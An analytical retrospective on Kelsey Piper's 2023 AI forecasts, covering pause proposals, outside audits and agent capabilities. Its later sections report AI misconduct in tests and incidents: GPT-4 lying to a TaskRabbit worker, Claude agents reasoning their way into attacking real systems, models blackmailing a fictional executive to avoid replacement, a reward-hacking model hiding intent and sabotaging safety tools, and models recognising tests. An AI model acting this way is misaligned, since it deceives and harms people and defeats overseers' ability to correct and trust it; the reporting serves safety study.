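# Kelsey Piper on The Ezra Klein Show in March 2023: the forecasts and what happened

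## The episode and what it can be shown to have said

On 21 March 2023 the New York Times journalist Ezra Klein released a podcast interview with Kelsey Piper, then a senior writer at the news site Vox, about where artificial intelligence was heading and what to do about it. A week earlier OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, had released its model GPT-4. The interview appeared in podcast feeds as The Ezra Klein Show's *Freaked Out? We Really Can Prepare for A.I.* and in the newspaper as Klein's *A.I. Is About to Get Much Weirder. Here's What to Watch For* (2023). Neither the podcast's notes nor the one-line summary beneath the newspaper's headline contains a list of forecasts, though the headline suggests one.

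Piper studied symbolic systems at Stanford University, where she founded a student group for effective altruism, a movement concerned with doing the most good with limited money and time. From 2018 she wrote for Future Perfect, the Vox section that covers the world from an effective altruist perspective. The movement already took the risk of human extinction seriously, which helps to explain why she was early to the subject of AI and which dangers she put first. She was writing about the risk of a COVID-19 pandemic in February 2020, and in May 2024 she reported that OpenAI had required departing employees to sign lifelong agreements not to criticise it. She is now a staff writer at the magazine The Argument.

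The sources used here do not include the transcript of the conversation, so no remarks from the recording are attributed to Piper or Klein below. The show's public account of the episode is a page of producers' notes containing some exam results, a list of topics and some recommended reading.

### GPT-4 and its exam scores

GPT-4 is a large language model, an AI system trained on very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. It can answer questions, write and code. On its launch page, OpenAI described two stages of training. In the first, the model learned to predict the next word in documents from the internet and licensed collections, which included both correct and incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A model at that stage may answer a question in ways far from what the user wanted, so OpenAI adjusted it in a second stage using people's judgements of its answers. The ability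 to pass exams came almost entirely from the first stage.

The finished GPT-4 accepted images as well as text. It had little information about events after September 2021, did not learn from experience, and could state falsehoods confidently. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, its training data and the computing power used to train it, citing competition and safety. OpenAI was and is a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time.

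Klein's producers opened their notes with three exam results, which they called stunning, as much for the pace of progress as for the scores. The table below lists those three first, then three results the producers left out, which come from the same list in OpenAI's report.

| Exam | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam (for US lawyers) | 213 of 400, about 10th percentile | 298 of 400, about 90th percentile |
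| LSAT (law school admission) | 149, about 40th percentile | 163, about 88th percentile |
| Advanced sommelier, theory | 46% | 77% |
| GRE writing (graduate admission) | 4 of 6, about 54th percentile | 4 of 6, about 54th percentile |
| AP English Literature (high school) | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd percentile | 2 of 5, 8th to 22nd percentile |
| Codeforces (programming contests) | rating 260, below 5th percentile | rating 392, below 5th percentile |

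So the leap was real but uneven. By these measures, GPT-4 wrote essays no better than its predecessor and was still very weak at contest programming. The producers also seem to have misread the sommelier result. They wrote that GPT-4 had done better than 77 percent of test-takers, but OpenAI listed the figure as a plain percentage in a column where it labelled ranks as such. The 77 is most likely a test score, and OpenAI gave no comparison with human candidates.

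The bar exam figure is more disputed. The National Conference of Bar Examiners, which writes the exam, publishes no percentiles, and OpenAI cited no source for its figure. Martínez (2024), in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance*, found a plausible source in a chart for the February 2019 exam in Illinois, which puts a score of 300 at the 90th percentile. But most people who take the exam in February failed it the previous July, and repeat candidates score much lower than first-time candidates. In Illinois in February 2021, for instance, there were 426 repeat candidates and 284 first-time candidates. On the most recent July chart, GPT-4's score of 298 is at about the 68th percentile.

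Martínez then used the examiners' official data to compare GPT-4 with narrower groups. Assuming that scores follow a normal curve, he put it at about the 62nd percentile of first-time candidates. Among those who passed, and so could practise law, it ranked at about the 48th percentile according to the paper's abstract and the 45th according to its table. On the essays, which make up half of the exam, it reached only about the 15th percentile of that group. The researchers from the legal technology company Casetext and Stanford's CodeX centre who ran the original test reject the lower ranking, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*.

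Martínez has the better case on the percentile, since few readers would take "top 10%" to mean the top tenth of a group in which most people had already failed. The rise from 213 to 298 points does not depend on percentiles, and Martínez also calls the gain over GPT-3.5 an impressive leap. He reproduced the multiple-choice score but doubted how the essays had been graded, so even the 298 is less certain than it looks.

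### The questions in the notes

The scores are followed by a list of what Klein and Piper discussed, starting with whether AI has coherent "goals" and whether that matters. This question is about alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its designers intend, including when nobody is checking. A system that reliably acts as though it had a goal its designers did not choose may cause much the same practical problems whether or not "goal" is the right word for what is inside it.

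The next item in the notes is whether the disasters ahead will be small enough to learn from or "truly catastrophic". People who work on AI risk often speak of a warning shot, an AI accident or misuse serious enough to prompt action but small enough to recover from. Much policy thinking depends on whether one comes before a catastrophe, because governments that can count on warning shots can risk regulating by trial and error.

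A third subject is the challenge of building "social technology" fast enough to withstand malicious uses of AI. The producers do not define the phrase, but it presumably covers the laws, habits and institutions a society uses to cope with a new tool. Speed matters especially for open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, because their makers cannot take them back once people have copied them.

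Klein and Piper also discussed whether to focus on slowing AI down, and what specific oversight and regulation could help. The bluntest option is a pause, an agreed or imposed halt to training more powerful models. Piper wrote an essay about one around the same time. A milder approach would make a company's next step depend on a dangerous-capability evaluation, which tests whether a model could do serious harm, such as copying itself or carrying out a cyberattack. Competition between the United States and China, also on the list of topics, is relevant to both approaches because the standard objection to restraint is that a rival would go ahead anyway.

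The producers attribute an opinion to Piper only once in the episode notes. Their list of subjects includes her reasons for having grown more hopeful in 2023 that regulators could keep up with AI. The notes don't give her earlier view, so the description would fit someone who had moved from despair to faint hope as well as someone who now expected good laws. It shows the direction in which her opinion had moved by March 2023, but little about how hopeful she had become.

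The notes contain nothing about agents or deception, two subjects that came to dominate the debate. An agent is an AI system that pursues a task over many steps by using tools, such as a browser or a code runner, with little human direction. Deception here means behaviour by an AI system that gives people a false belief and helps the system complete a task; the word doesn't imply consciousness. Klein and Piper may well have talked about both subjects, but the expectations about them that can be checked come from other texts of the time, including OpenAI's account of its safety tests on GPT-4.

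### Two works the notes cite

The producers list four articles mentioned in the conversation. One is Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity*, which Vox published on 21 December 2018. It answers nine questions for readers new to the subject.

The episode's central argument starts from small failures. Researchers who wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump rewarded them for how high their feet rose, and the creatures grew into tall poles and did flips. This met the target but wasn't what the researchers wanted. Piper argued that the same gap between what a system is rewarded for and what people want becomes dangerous as systems grow more capable. Drawing on the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, she added that a system with almost any goal, even without malice, has reason to gather resources and resist being switched off, since both help it reach the goal.

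She then addressed the objection that people could just turn the machine off. She argued that a capable system could predict which answers would get it shut down and avoid giving them, or pretend to be less able than it was. With internet access, it could send copies of itself elsewhere. Piper also described recursive self-improvement, in which an AI that is good at building AI systems builds a better one, which then builds one better still. She contrasted these risks with the state of preparation in 2018, when by one estimate around 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety and there was "shockingly little" policy planning.

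Much of this is conditional. Piper described what a sufficiently capable system would do but did not say when one would arrive, noting that experts disagreed intensely about timing. Some of her remarks about the technology of the day were soon outdated, such as her statement that nobody knew how to design a system that reads a book and retains an understanding of its concepts. The article also includes a disclosure that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the safety organisations it describes.

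Piper's article explains why one might worry about AI, and *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) discusses why the people who were worried had done so little to slow it down. Katja Grace published the essay on the website of the research group AI Impacts on 22 December 2022. She wrote that people who feared extinction had spent a decade and a half on the hugely ambitious project of designing a safe superhuman machine, while dismissing efforts to delay a dangerous one as unrealistic. She used "slowing down" to mean a lower overall pace, a shift of effort towards safer kinds of research, or a halt to particular kinds of work until there was good reason to think them safe.

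Grace argued that this kind of restraint is ordinary. Her examples include human cloning, nuclear energy, the genetic modification of food, and vaccines against strep A. The US drug regulator banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the disease killed about 500,000 people a year. That case also shows how easily caution can do harm, but Grace's argument requires only that economic value does not guarantee that a technology will be developed on schedule.

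The harder objection concerns rivals, and Grace answered it with a game. Two players each decide whether to build weapons. A player gives up one unit to build, and a player who builds alone takes the other's ten. Each player then does better by building, whatever the other does, and the result is an arms race. The game changes if any building brings a 50 percent chance that both players lose everything. If the other player holds back, building loses one unit on average and holding back loses nothing. If the other player builds, building loses six on average and holding back loses ten. Each player does best by copying the other, so mutual restraint can last.

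The result depends heavily on the chance of ruin. With Grace's payoffs, building is the better choice whatever the rival does if that chance is below 45 percent, and the median AI researcher in a survey she cites put the chance of human extinction at 5 to 10 percent. At those odds the game is an arms race again. That changes if extinction counts as far worse than losing to a rival, which the toy payoffs do not assume, and Grace says she made those numbers up. In a more elaborate model she found a case for going slowly even with a 7 percent chance of doom, because in that model one side's safety work partly protects the other side too. She established that an arms race can't be assumed. She tentatively favored slowing down, partly because even one extra year gives researchers time to work and governments time to change their minds.

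Grace's essay appears in the notes, which shows that it came up in the conversation but not that Piper agreed with it.

### How the verdicts work

Each expectation below is listed with its source and date and given one of four verdicts, based on events up to December 2026. "Borne out" means that events matched the claim as originally worded. "Partly borne out" means that something of the predicted kind happened, but later, more weakly or more narrowly than the claim implied. "Not borne out" means that the claim's deadline passed without result or that events went the other way. "Still open" means that the evidence cannot yet settle the claim, as with most claims about what far more capable systems would do. The questions in the show's notes receive no verdict because they are not predictions.

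## The race between AI companies and the case for slowing it

In an open letter published on 29 March 2023, eight days after the episode, the Future of Life Institute asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The signatories included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose it if the companies didn't act quickly. Piper responded the next day with the essay *Is it time for a pause?* on Planned Obsolescence, her blog with Ajeya Cotra about alignment and the future of AI. She wrote that she would slow AI development at once if it were up to her, but that she doubted this pause would help.

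### What Piper wanted the time for

Piper thought people could solve the problem of making AI safe, but might not do so in time. She was much more optimistic if they had twenty years than if they had five. Most AI research happens in too many places for anyone to slow it by decree. Training ever larger language models would be easier to slow, because few companies can afford it.

A slowdown would help only if researchers could use the extra time. They had speculated about alignment for decades, and Piper argued that they finally had models powerful enough to experiment on. They could try to understand those models, change their behaviour, measure their abilities and notice when they were deceptive. She called the moment "an obvious golden age for alignment work" and expected a lot of progress within five years. Delaying the next model would give research on the existing ones a chance to catch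 up.

Piper ideally wanted developers to pause, test, train a slightly bigger model and pause again. She thought the most important pause would come later, just before someone trained a model able "to obsolete humans entirely", and would have to last as long as the alignment work required. In her view, stopping in 2023 was useful mostly as preparation for recognising that point.

Piper was unsure that a six-month halt would serve this purpose. It could change everything if companies and governments used the time to agree on binding standards and build good tests. If the labs went back to work afterwards without doing so, people might conclude that the pause had been for show. She was "much more excited" about having outsiders audit each new generation of models for dangerous capabilities, with oversight starting before a company trains a dangerous model. Pauses are hard to enforce, and the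 least cooperative companies can ignore a voluntary one.

She also worried that the request would affect companies unevenly. Most labs could not have trained anything larger than GPT-4 within six months anyway, so it might have affected only OpenAI. While OpenAI waited, its rivals could rush to build models of GPT-4's size. OpenAI would then end the pause with a smaller lead and more reason to hurry, and might start an even larger training run than it had planned. Piper preferred a policy that burdened every company, partly because a rule that looks like an attempt to hurt a commercial rival gets less support.

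### Barnett's objection

A reader of the essay's copy on the Effective Altruism Forum quoted a more critical analysis by the AI researcher Matthew Barnett and added a summary, made with GPT, of an earlier thread of his. Barnett argued that AI progresses both because companies train larger models and because researchers find algorithms that get more out of the same computing power. Algorithms can keep improving during a ban on large training runs, so the longer the ban lasts, the bigger the jump a company can make when it ends. Barnett called this stored-up potential a "hardware overhang". He thought sudden progress was more dangerous than gradual progress because it is harder to predict and cope with.

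The problem grows with the length of the halt. Suppose, for illustration, that better algorithms and chips quadruple what a company can get from its training budget each year. The same budget would then go twice as far after a six-month halt and 16 times as far after a two-year halt. The objection is therefore fairly weak against the open letter's six-month minimum and much stronger against a long halt.

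A government could in theory lift a long ban in stages. Barnett considered this very risky because a war, for example, might lead the United States to drop the ban overnight. Fear of a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the ban ended would also tempt people to keep extending it, which would make the jump larger. Piper's series of small steps has the same weakness because it works only while everyone keeps to it.

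Barnett shared Piper's concern about OpenAI's lead. According to the reader's summary, he thought one company well ahead is safer than several close together, because the leader can slow down as it approaches dangerous AI without being overtaken. On this view, a halt that shrank OpenAI's lead would give the company more incentive to cut corners.

Nobody imposed the moratorium, so the overhang argument remains untested. OpenAI lost its comfortable lead anyway. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the rival lab Anthropic, wrote in November 2026 that US frontier companies are "rarely more than a few months apart" (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Barnett's premise about close races has held up better. By July 2026, AI developers increasingly agreed that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but no lab could risk slowing down alone, according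 to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). This is much the same trap as the arms race in Grace's first game.

### More companies and stronger models

Piper suggested that OpenAI might be the only company able to go beyond GPT-4. That was close to the truth in March 2023, but she underestimated Google. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, and that December it said the largest version did better than GPT-4 on most benchmarks.

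A halt at today's frontier would affect at least half a dozen companies, so Piper's complaint about singling out one company is much weaker now. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, ran a pilot study of the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Musk's AI business, now part of SpaceX, and several Chinese developers of open-weight models have also passed GPT-4. An exact count by model size is impossible because OpenAI never disclosed GPT-4's size.

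She also predicted that the next generation of language models would be "even more powerful and scary than GPT-4", and the one after that scarier still. The prediction about power is easy to confirm. Piper saw no slowdown at the end of 2025, as she made plain in the subtitle of *Looking back at a year of AI cope and progress* (2025), and progress then sped up. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times.

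Fear can't be measured that way, but the reactions of officials and companies are some guide to it, and they bear out the prediction. Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, Fortune (2026) reported, and OpenAI delayed the full rollout of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. That summer OpenAI also paused parts of its frontier development when its agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026). Although AI companies may benefit from describing their products as formidable, they gain little from taking them off the market.

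### Slowing down becomes a mainstream view

In the same essay Piper called slowing AI progress "a much more mainstream view than it was six months ago". In 2025 the Future of Life Institute gathered more than 50,000 signatures for a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which called for a way to slow AI progress. It had 1,134 signatures at launch, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*. The software developer Simon Willison later reported 1,324 signatories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

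The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". As Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*, they were asking for the ability to slow development and left open when to use it. The 2023 signatories wanted the labs to stop immediately.

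In September, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He cited the Hugging Face incident and AI's growing role in building its successors. He also dismissed the 2023 proposals. He argued that the models of that time could not act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree, so studying their alignment risks would have been like learning human psychology from experiments on bacteria.

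This contradicts Piper's "golden age". Amodei is probably right that a month of research on a 2026 model teaches more about dangerous behaviour than a month on GPT-4 would have. But Piper wanted several years of work on the existing models and saw an early halt mainly as practice for a later one, so her view on timing is closer to his than his dismissal of 2023 suggests. They differ on whether to stop at all. Piper wanted developers at the brink to wait as long as necessary, while Amodei, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", in part because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

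That second essay, from November, outlines legislation that would cover risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing of the frontier as a whole. Amodei also announced two voluntary steps by Anthropic. The company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to secure its model weights and improve alignment. It would also wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. He proposes a wait of 60 to 90 days in the law, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, citing Reuters.

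In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Olle Häggström, a mathematician who wants the companies to stop altogether, wrote that he found the 14 days so inadequate that he was nearly speechless. The six-week delay is a larger concession when rivals are only months behind. Both steps are voluntary, however. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* describes how frontier companies' policies had included conditions for halting development when safeguards fell short, but Anthropic had already dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. That November, a Center for AI Safety statement called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and its organisers cited that decision.

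Piper's worry about rules that favour particular companies has also returned, this time over proposals from the leader in the race. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objected that Amodei's company was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when he called for a slowdown, though Karpf agreed that an unregulated race was the worst course.

Piper's statement has held up as a claim about opinion, more strongly than she could have known. The heads of leading labs now say publicly that development should slow, though their binding commitments do not go as far as their stated views.

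### Auditors inside the companies

The outside audit, Piper's preferred request, took three and a half years to come close to full strength. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". Six METR employees received company equipment, workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) wrote in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions.

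METR's first results under high access, published on 5 November, show the value of such an audit. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic had estimated that AI was speeding up its research by a factor of less than two. Anthropic was less certain in the confidential version that METR read. Its central estimate there was just under two, and it thought a higher figure was "plausible", according to Brinsa (2026) in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators. Someone who read only the public report could not have known how close Anthropic was to its threshold.

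METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR wrote that Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. This public disagreement shows that METR has some independence from the company it was auditing.

The audit's main weakness is that outsiders cannot check most of the reasoning. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable in a race, but the redactions leave the public relying on METR's judgement. Piper has proposed that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and Mowshowitz endorsed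 the idea as a way to obtain the full report.

OpenAI's programme is narrower. On 16 November it named four outside organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research is to examine whether models covertly work against their developers and whether safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts. Transluce is reviewing OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse the internal workings of models, chiefly to help OpenAI's researchers (Mowshowitz 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*).

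The terms of these embedded assessments vary. Apollo has six people inside OpenAI for four months and may publicly explain the limits of its work, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce has six weeks from early December. It takes no payment, but OpenAI must approve its staff and can request redactions. Its team can study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but may not publish anything about such models. Transluce wrote in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access".

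OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Critics told NPR that the programme fell far short of this (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). None of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages, and Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee it hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

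The Hugging Face incident has also changed what counts as a good audit. Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research argued in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the problem, which arose much earlier in development. Piper partly anticipated this when she called for oversight before dangerous models are trained, though an audit of each new generation could easily have meant a test of the finished model.

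Audits and pauses can be combined. *Coordinated Pausing* proposes that a developer whose model fails a set of dangerous-capability tests pause some of its work, and that other developers then do the same while they investigate. Without such a rule, a company can continue training even after an auditor reports that it has crossed a safety threshold. Antitrust law is an obstacle because it may bar competitors from agreeing to pause.

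Events have partly supported Piper's judgement that audits were a better request than the six-month halt. Companies that never accepted the halt have given auditors access, and the auditors have found things the public didn't know. But the access is still voluntary and recent, and OpenAI's is tightly limited.

### Three years, five years

Piper's essay also said that many people building powerful AI expected to "stumble on" a system that would change the world forever in three to five years. She thought they were "reasonably likely to be wrong", though she was not sure, and suspected they would be entirely right if given fifteen or twenty years. The three years ended in March 2026, and the five will end in March 2028.

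Piper was right to doubt the three-year forecast, which failed even by the AI builders' own account. In early 2026, Amodei still placed "a country of geniuses in a data center" a few years away in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*.

The five-year version looks much stronger than it did in March, because AI has already changed mathematics permanently. In October 2026 OpenAI released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem about the limits of efficient computation. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in number theory, followed in November, also produced with AI.

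Their effect on the wider economy is harder to find. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), estimated that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3 percent, or about 0.6 percent with the accompanying stock market boom. These figures reflect spending on AI and the wealth of its investors more than the value of the work AI does. Productivity gains would be better evidence of that value, but Furman called the signs of them "debatable and not large", which counts against the idea that AI has already transformed the world.

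Piper had predicted a split of this kind. The subtitle of her *AI predictions for 2026* (2025) predicted a transformed digital world and added, "Your day-to-day life will be basically the same." The digital prediction was borne out. Amodei observed in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI models wrote most of the code at the leading AI companies by 2026, when four years earlier they could hardly write one sensible line. Furman's findings fit the prediction about daily life, but "basically the same" is vague enough to stay true even if daily life changes a good deal.

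In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly but argue that people and organisations will determine how fast its effects are felt. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. Mathematical work is among the easiest to check, so AI's success there may be a poor guide to how soon it will run a hospital or a ministry.

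The outcome by March 2028 depends heavily on how far AI can automate its own development. The researcher Benjamin Todd, whom Mowshowitz quotes, extrapolated Anthropic's internal data and found near-full automation of its research plausible by the end of 2027, three months before the deadline. Such trends may not continue. If Kapoor and his co-authors are right, a world-changing system could also exist for years before it changed most people's lives. Piper wrote only about developers coming upon such a system, so it would count even if its effects came later. It is not yet clear whether she was right to doubt the five-year deadline.

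## Agents, goals and deception

METR's *Update on ARC's recent eval efforts* (2023) appeared on 17 March, four days before the episode. METR was then a team inside the nonprofit Alignment Research Center (ARC). The update described an attempt to find out whether GPT-4 could gain resources and copy itself. It was probably the best public evidence that week of what a language model could do as an agent.

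The test was relevant to Piper's 2018 worry about systems that gather resources and resist being switched off. OpenAI raised much the same worry in its GPT-4 technical report, and gave ARC early versions of GPT-4 to see whether the model could act that way.

### How ARC tested GPT-4

A language model by itself only produces text, so ARC connected GPT-4 to a program that ran in a loop. The model wrote a command, the program carried it out, and the result went back into the prompt so the model could choose its next step. It could run code, reason in steps and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC wanted to know whether such a program, running on a rented server with a little money and an account with a language model service, could earn more money, set up copies of itself and become harder to shut down. The testers wrote the goal of gaining power into the prompt.

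ARC's testers first asked the model for plans, then worked through the individual tasks with it, running its commands on a real server under supervision. Where a step would have been illegal, they faked the result and watched what the model did next. Volunteers or ARC employees played the targets of its scam emails.

GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself. In *Crash Testing GPT-4* (2023), Beth Barnes, who led the team that tested it, said, for example, that it could describe every stage of an email scam but got them in the wrong order, sending people to a website it hadn't built yet. She was more impressed by how quickly it grasped the complicated set-up of servers and tools, which she had found hard to explain to people.

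The test had two limits that could have hidden some of the model's abilities. ARC never had access to the version that OpenAI released, which could handle longer texts and was better at solving problems. ARC also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on examples of the task). OpenAI acknowledged in its report that a reliable judgement would require both the released version and fine-tuning.

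Human help, by contrast, made GPT-4 look more capable. Testers sometimes had it produce several options and picked the most promising, or corrected statements it had made up. Barnes explained that they were trying to estimate an upper bound by removing the kinds of mistakes that fine-tuning would probably remove. GPT-4 fell short even with this help, which makes its failure more informative, but the help also makes anything it did achieve weaker evidence of what it could have done alone.

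### The TaskRabbit worker

The best-known part of the test involved TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs. GPT-4 needed someone to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. When the testers prompted the model to reason out loud, it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see, and the worker supplied the answer.

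GPT-4 had no way to use the web, so a researcher acted as its browser, following its instructions on where to click and pasting its messages into the chat. The researcher would have taken over if a message had been likely to upset the worker. *How the Alignment Research Center Maligned GPT-4*, an essay by a self-described layperson, complains that most people have heard only sensational accounts of a lying AI that manipulated a worker. The complaint is fair about how independently GPT-4 acted, but it was still deception in the sense used here, because in OpenAI's account the model itself produced the excuse and the worker then did the task.

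Barnes also thought it made little difference that a human had stood in for the browser, because a working browser tool was "around the corner". She was right. By the time her interview appeared in June 2023, ChatGPT had plug-ins that gave it web access.

### Does a dangerous model need goals?

The episode's notes include the question of whether AI has coherent "goals" and whether that matters. One answer is that only behaviour matters. A person who loses money to an automated scam is no better off if the program had no real wish to take it. OpenAI took roughly this view in its report when it called some model behaviour "agentic", which it used to mean able to plan and accomplish goals, without implying sentience. ARC's test of whether GPT-4 could replicate itself also required no theory of the model's goals, since a criminal could tell a model with that ability to use it.

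The opposing case is that GPT-4 planned to gain power because ARC's prompt told it to, so its plans don't show that it would have sought power otherwise. On this view, a model's apparent goals come from the prompt and the design of the test, and they end when the task does. The remedy would then be to control who gives the instructions and what tools the model can use.

The two sides disagree most about how much to trust a good test result. A model with a stable goal that carried over from one task to the next could behave well whenever it detected a test and wait for a better opportunity. Barnes worried about this in 2023, when she described a model that might say whatever earned it a reward until it was confident that training was over. A model whose goals change with its prompts has no reason to wait. Coherence therefore matters much more for the most extreme scenarios, in which an AI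 system plans against its developers over a long period, than for ordinary accidents.

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) provides the clearest evidence on accidents. It covers four cases in which Claude, the company's AI model, broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises built by the same outside partner. Claude was told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

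Claude never stopped working on the exercise it had been given, though it sometimes tried to end the task. It did not hide what it had done or coordinate with other agents. This is strong evidence that a model can do real damage without any aim beyond its assignment. The false instructions only partly explain Claude's behavior. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the targets were real, Claude Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater risk of harm and still attacked.

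Anthropic called the two faults "recklessness", a willingness to cause harm in single-minded pursuit of a task, and "biased reasoning", reading the evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on. Security Affairs' *A New Claude's Sandbox Failure Shows How AI Can Rationalize Real-World Harm* reports that the rate of severely harmful actions in recreations of the scenarios fell from 82 percent to between 31 and 33 percent with newer models. This is a large improvement, but a model that does severe harm in nearly a third of such runs is still unsafe to leave alone with hacking tools.

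### How long agents can work

These models could do far more damage than GPT-4 because they can keep working for much longer. METR's standard way to measure this is by the length of task an agent can complete. Its researchers time skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and have AI agents attempt the same ones. They then fit a curve relating an agent's chance of success to the time people needed, and find the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. This length measures difficulty in human working time, and the agent may finish much sooner.

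When METR published the method in March 2025, it put GPT-4 at about five minutes and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, at a little under an hour. The figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. At that rate, it would double three more times by December 2026, to about seven hours. The best agents have matched or beaten that pace, since they can now often complete programming work that would take a skilled person a day or more.

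An agent that fails half the time still needs someone to check its work, and the task length drops sharply if METR requires success in 80 percent of attempts. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score. Even so, the change since 2023 is very large. An agent that works for hours will also run into more barriers than one that gives up after a few minutes, and how it responds to them is a safety question.

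### Blackmail in a simulated office

In 2025 Anthropic tested how models behave when their position is under threat. Its researchers put Claude Opus 4 in a simulated company and let it read internal emails, which suggested that the company would shut it down and revealed that a fictional executive was having an affair. In one run the model threatened to expose the affair. According to The Jerusalem Post, blackmail and similar misconduct occurred in as many as 96 percent of tests, most often when the model faced replacement or its assigned goals conflicted. Other companies' models behaved similarly, often against direct instructions.

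Piper's 2018 claim that AI systems would resist being switched off was therefore partly right. Models did resist, but in a situation that researchers had built to provoke it, and Anthropic had seen no evidence of it in real use. The 96 percent figure comes from a scenario in which the model had one obvious way to avoid being switched off, and it is little evidence of how often models will face such a situation in real use.

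Another Anthropic experiment, from November 2025, is harder to attribute to a leading prompt. The company trained an experimental model on real coding exercises that it had used in developing Claude, and the model learned to cheat on them. According to IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'*, the model then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, though nobody had trained it to do any of this. The article's headline says that it hid dangerous intent 70 percent of the time. The bad behaviour spread from one fault in training to situations unrelated to coding. This is closer to a coherent goal than anything in ARC's test, but it is far from proof of one.

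The most serious published criticism of such experiments came from Anthropic itself. In October 2025 it declined to give full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on three families of extreme scenarios, covering blackmail, attempted murder and framing someone for financial crimes. The model had often stated that it was being tested, the company explained in a passage quoted by Willison (2025). Anthropic suspected that the model also recognised tests when it didn't say so, and did not trust the results to represent its behaviour in a real emergency. Barnes had feared something close to this two years earlier. A model that recognises a test may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because the scenario seems to call for a villain.

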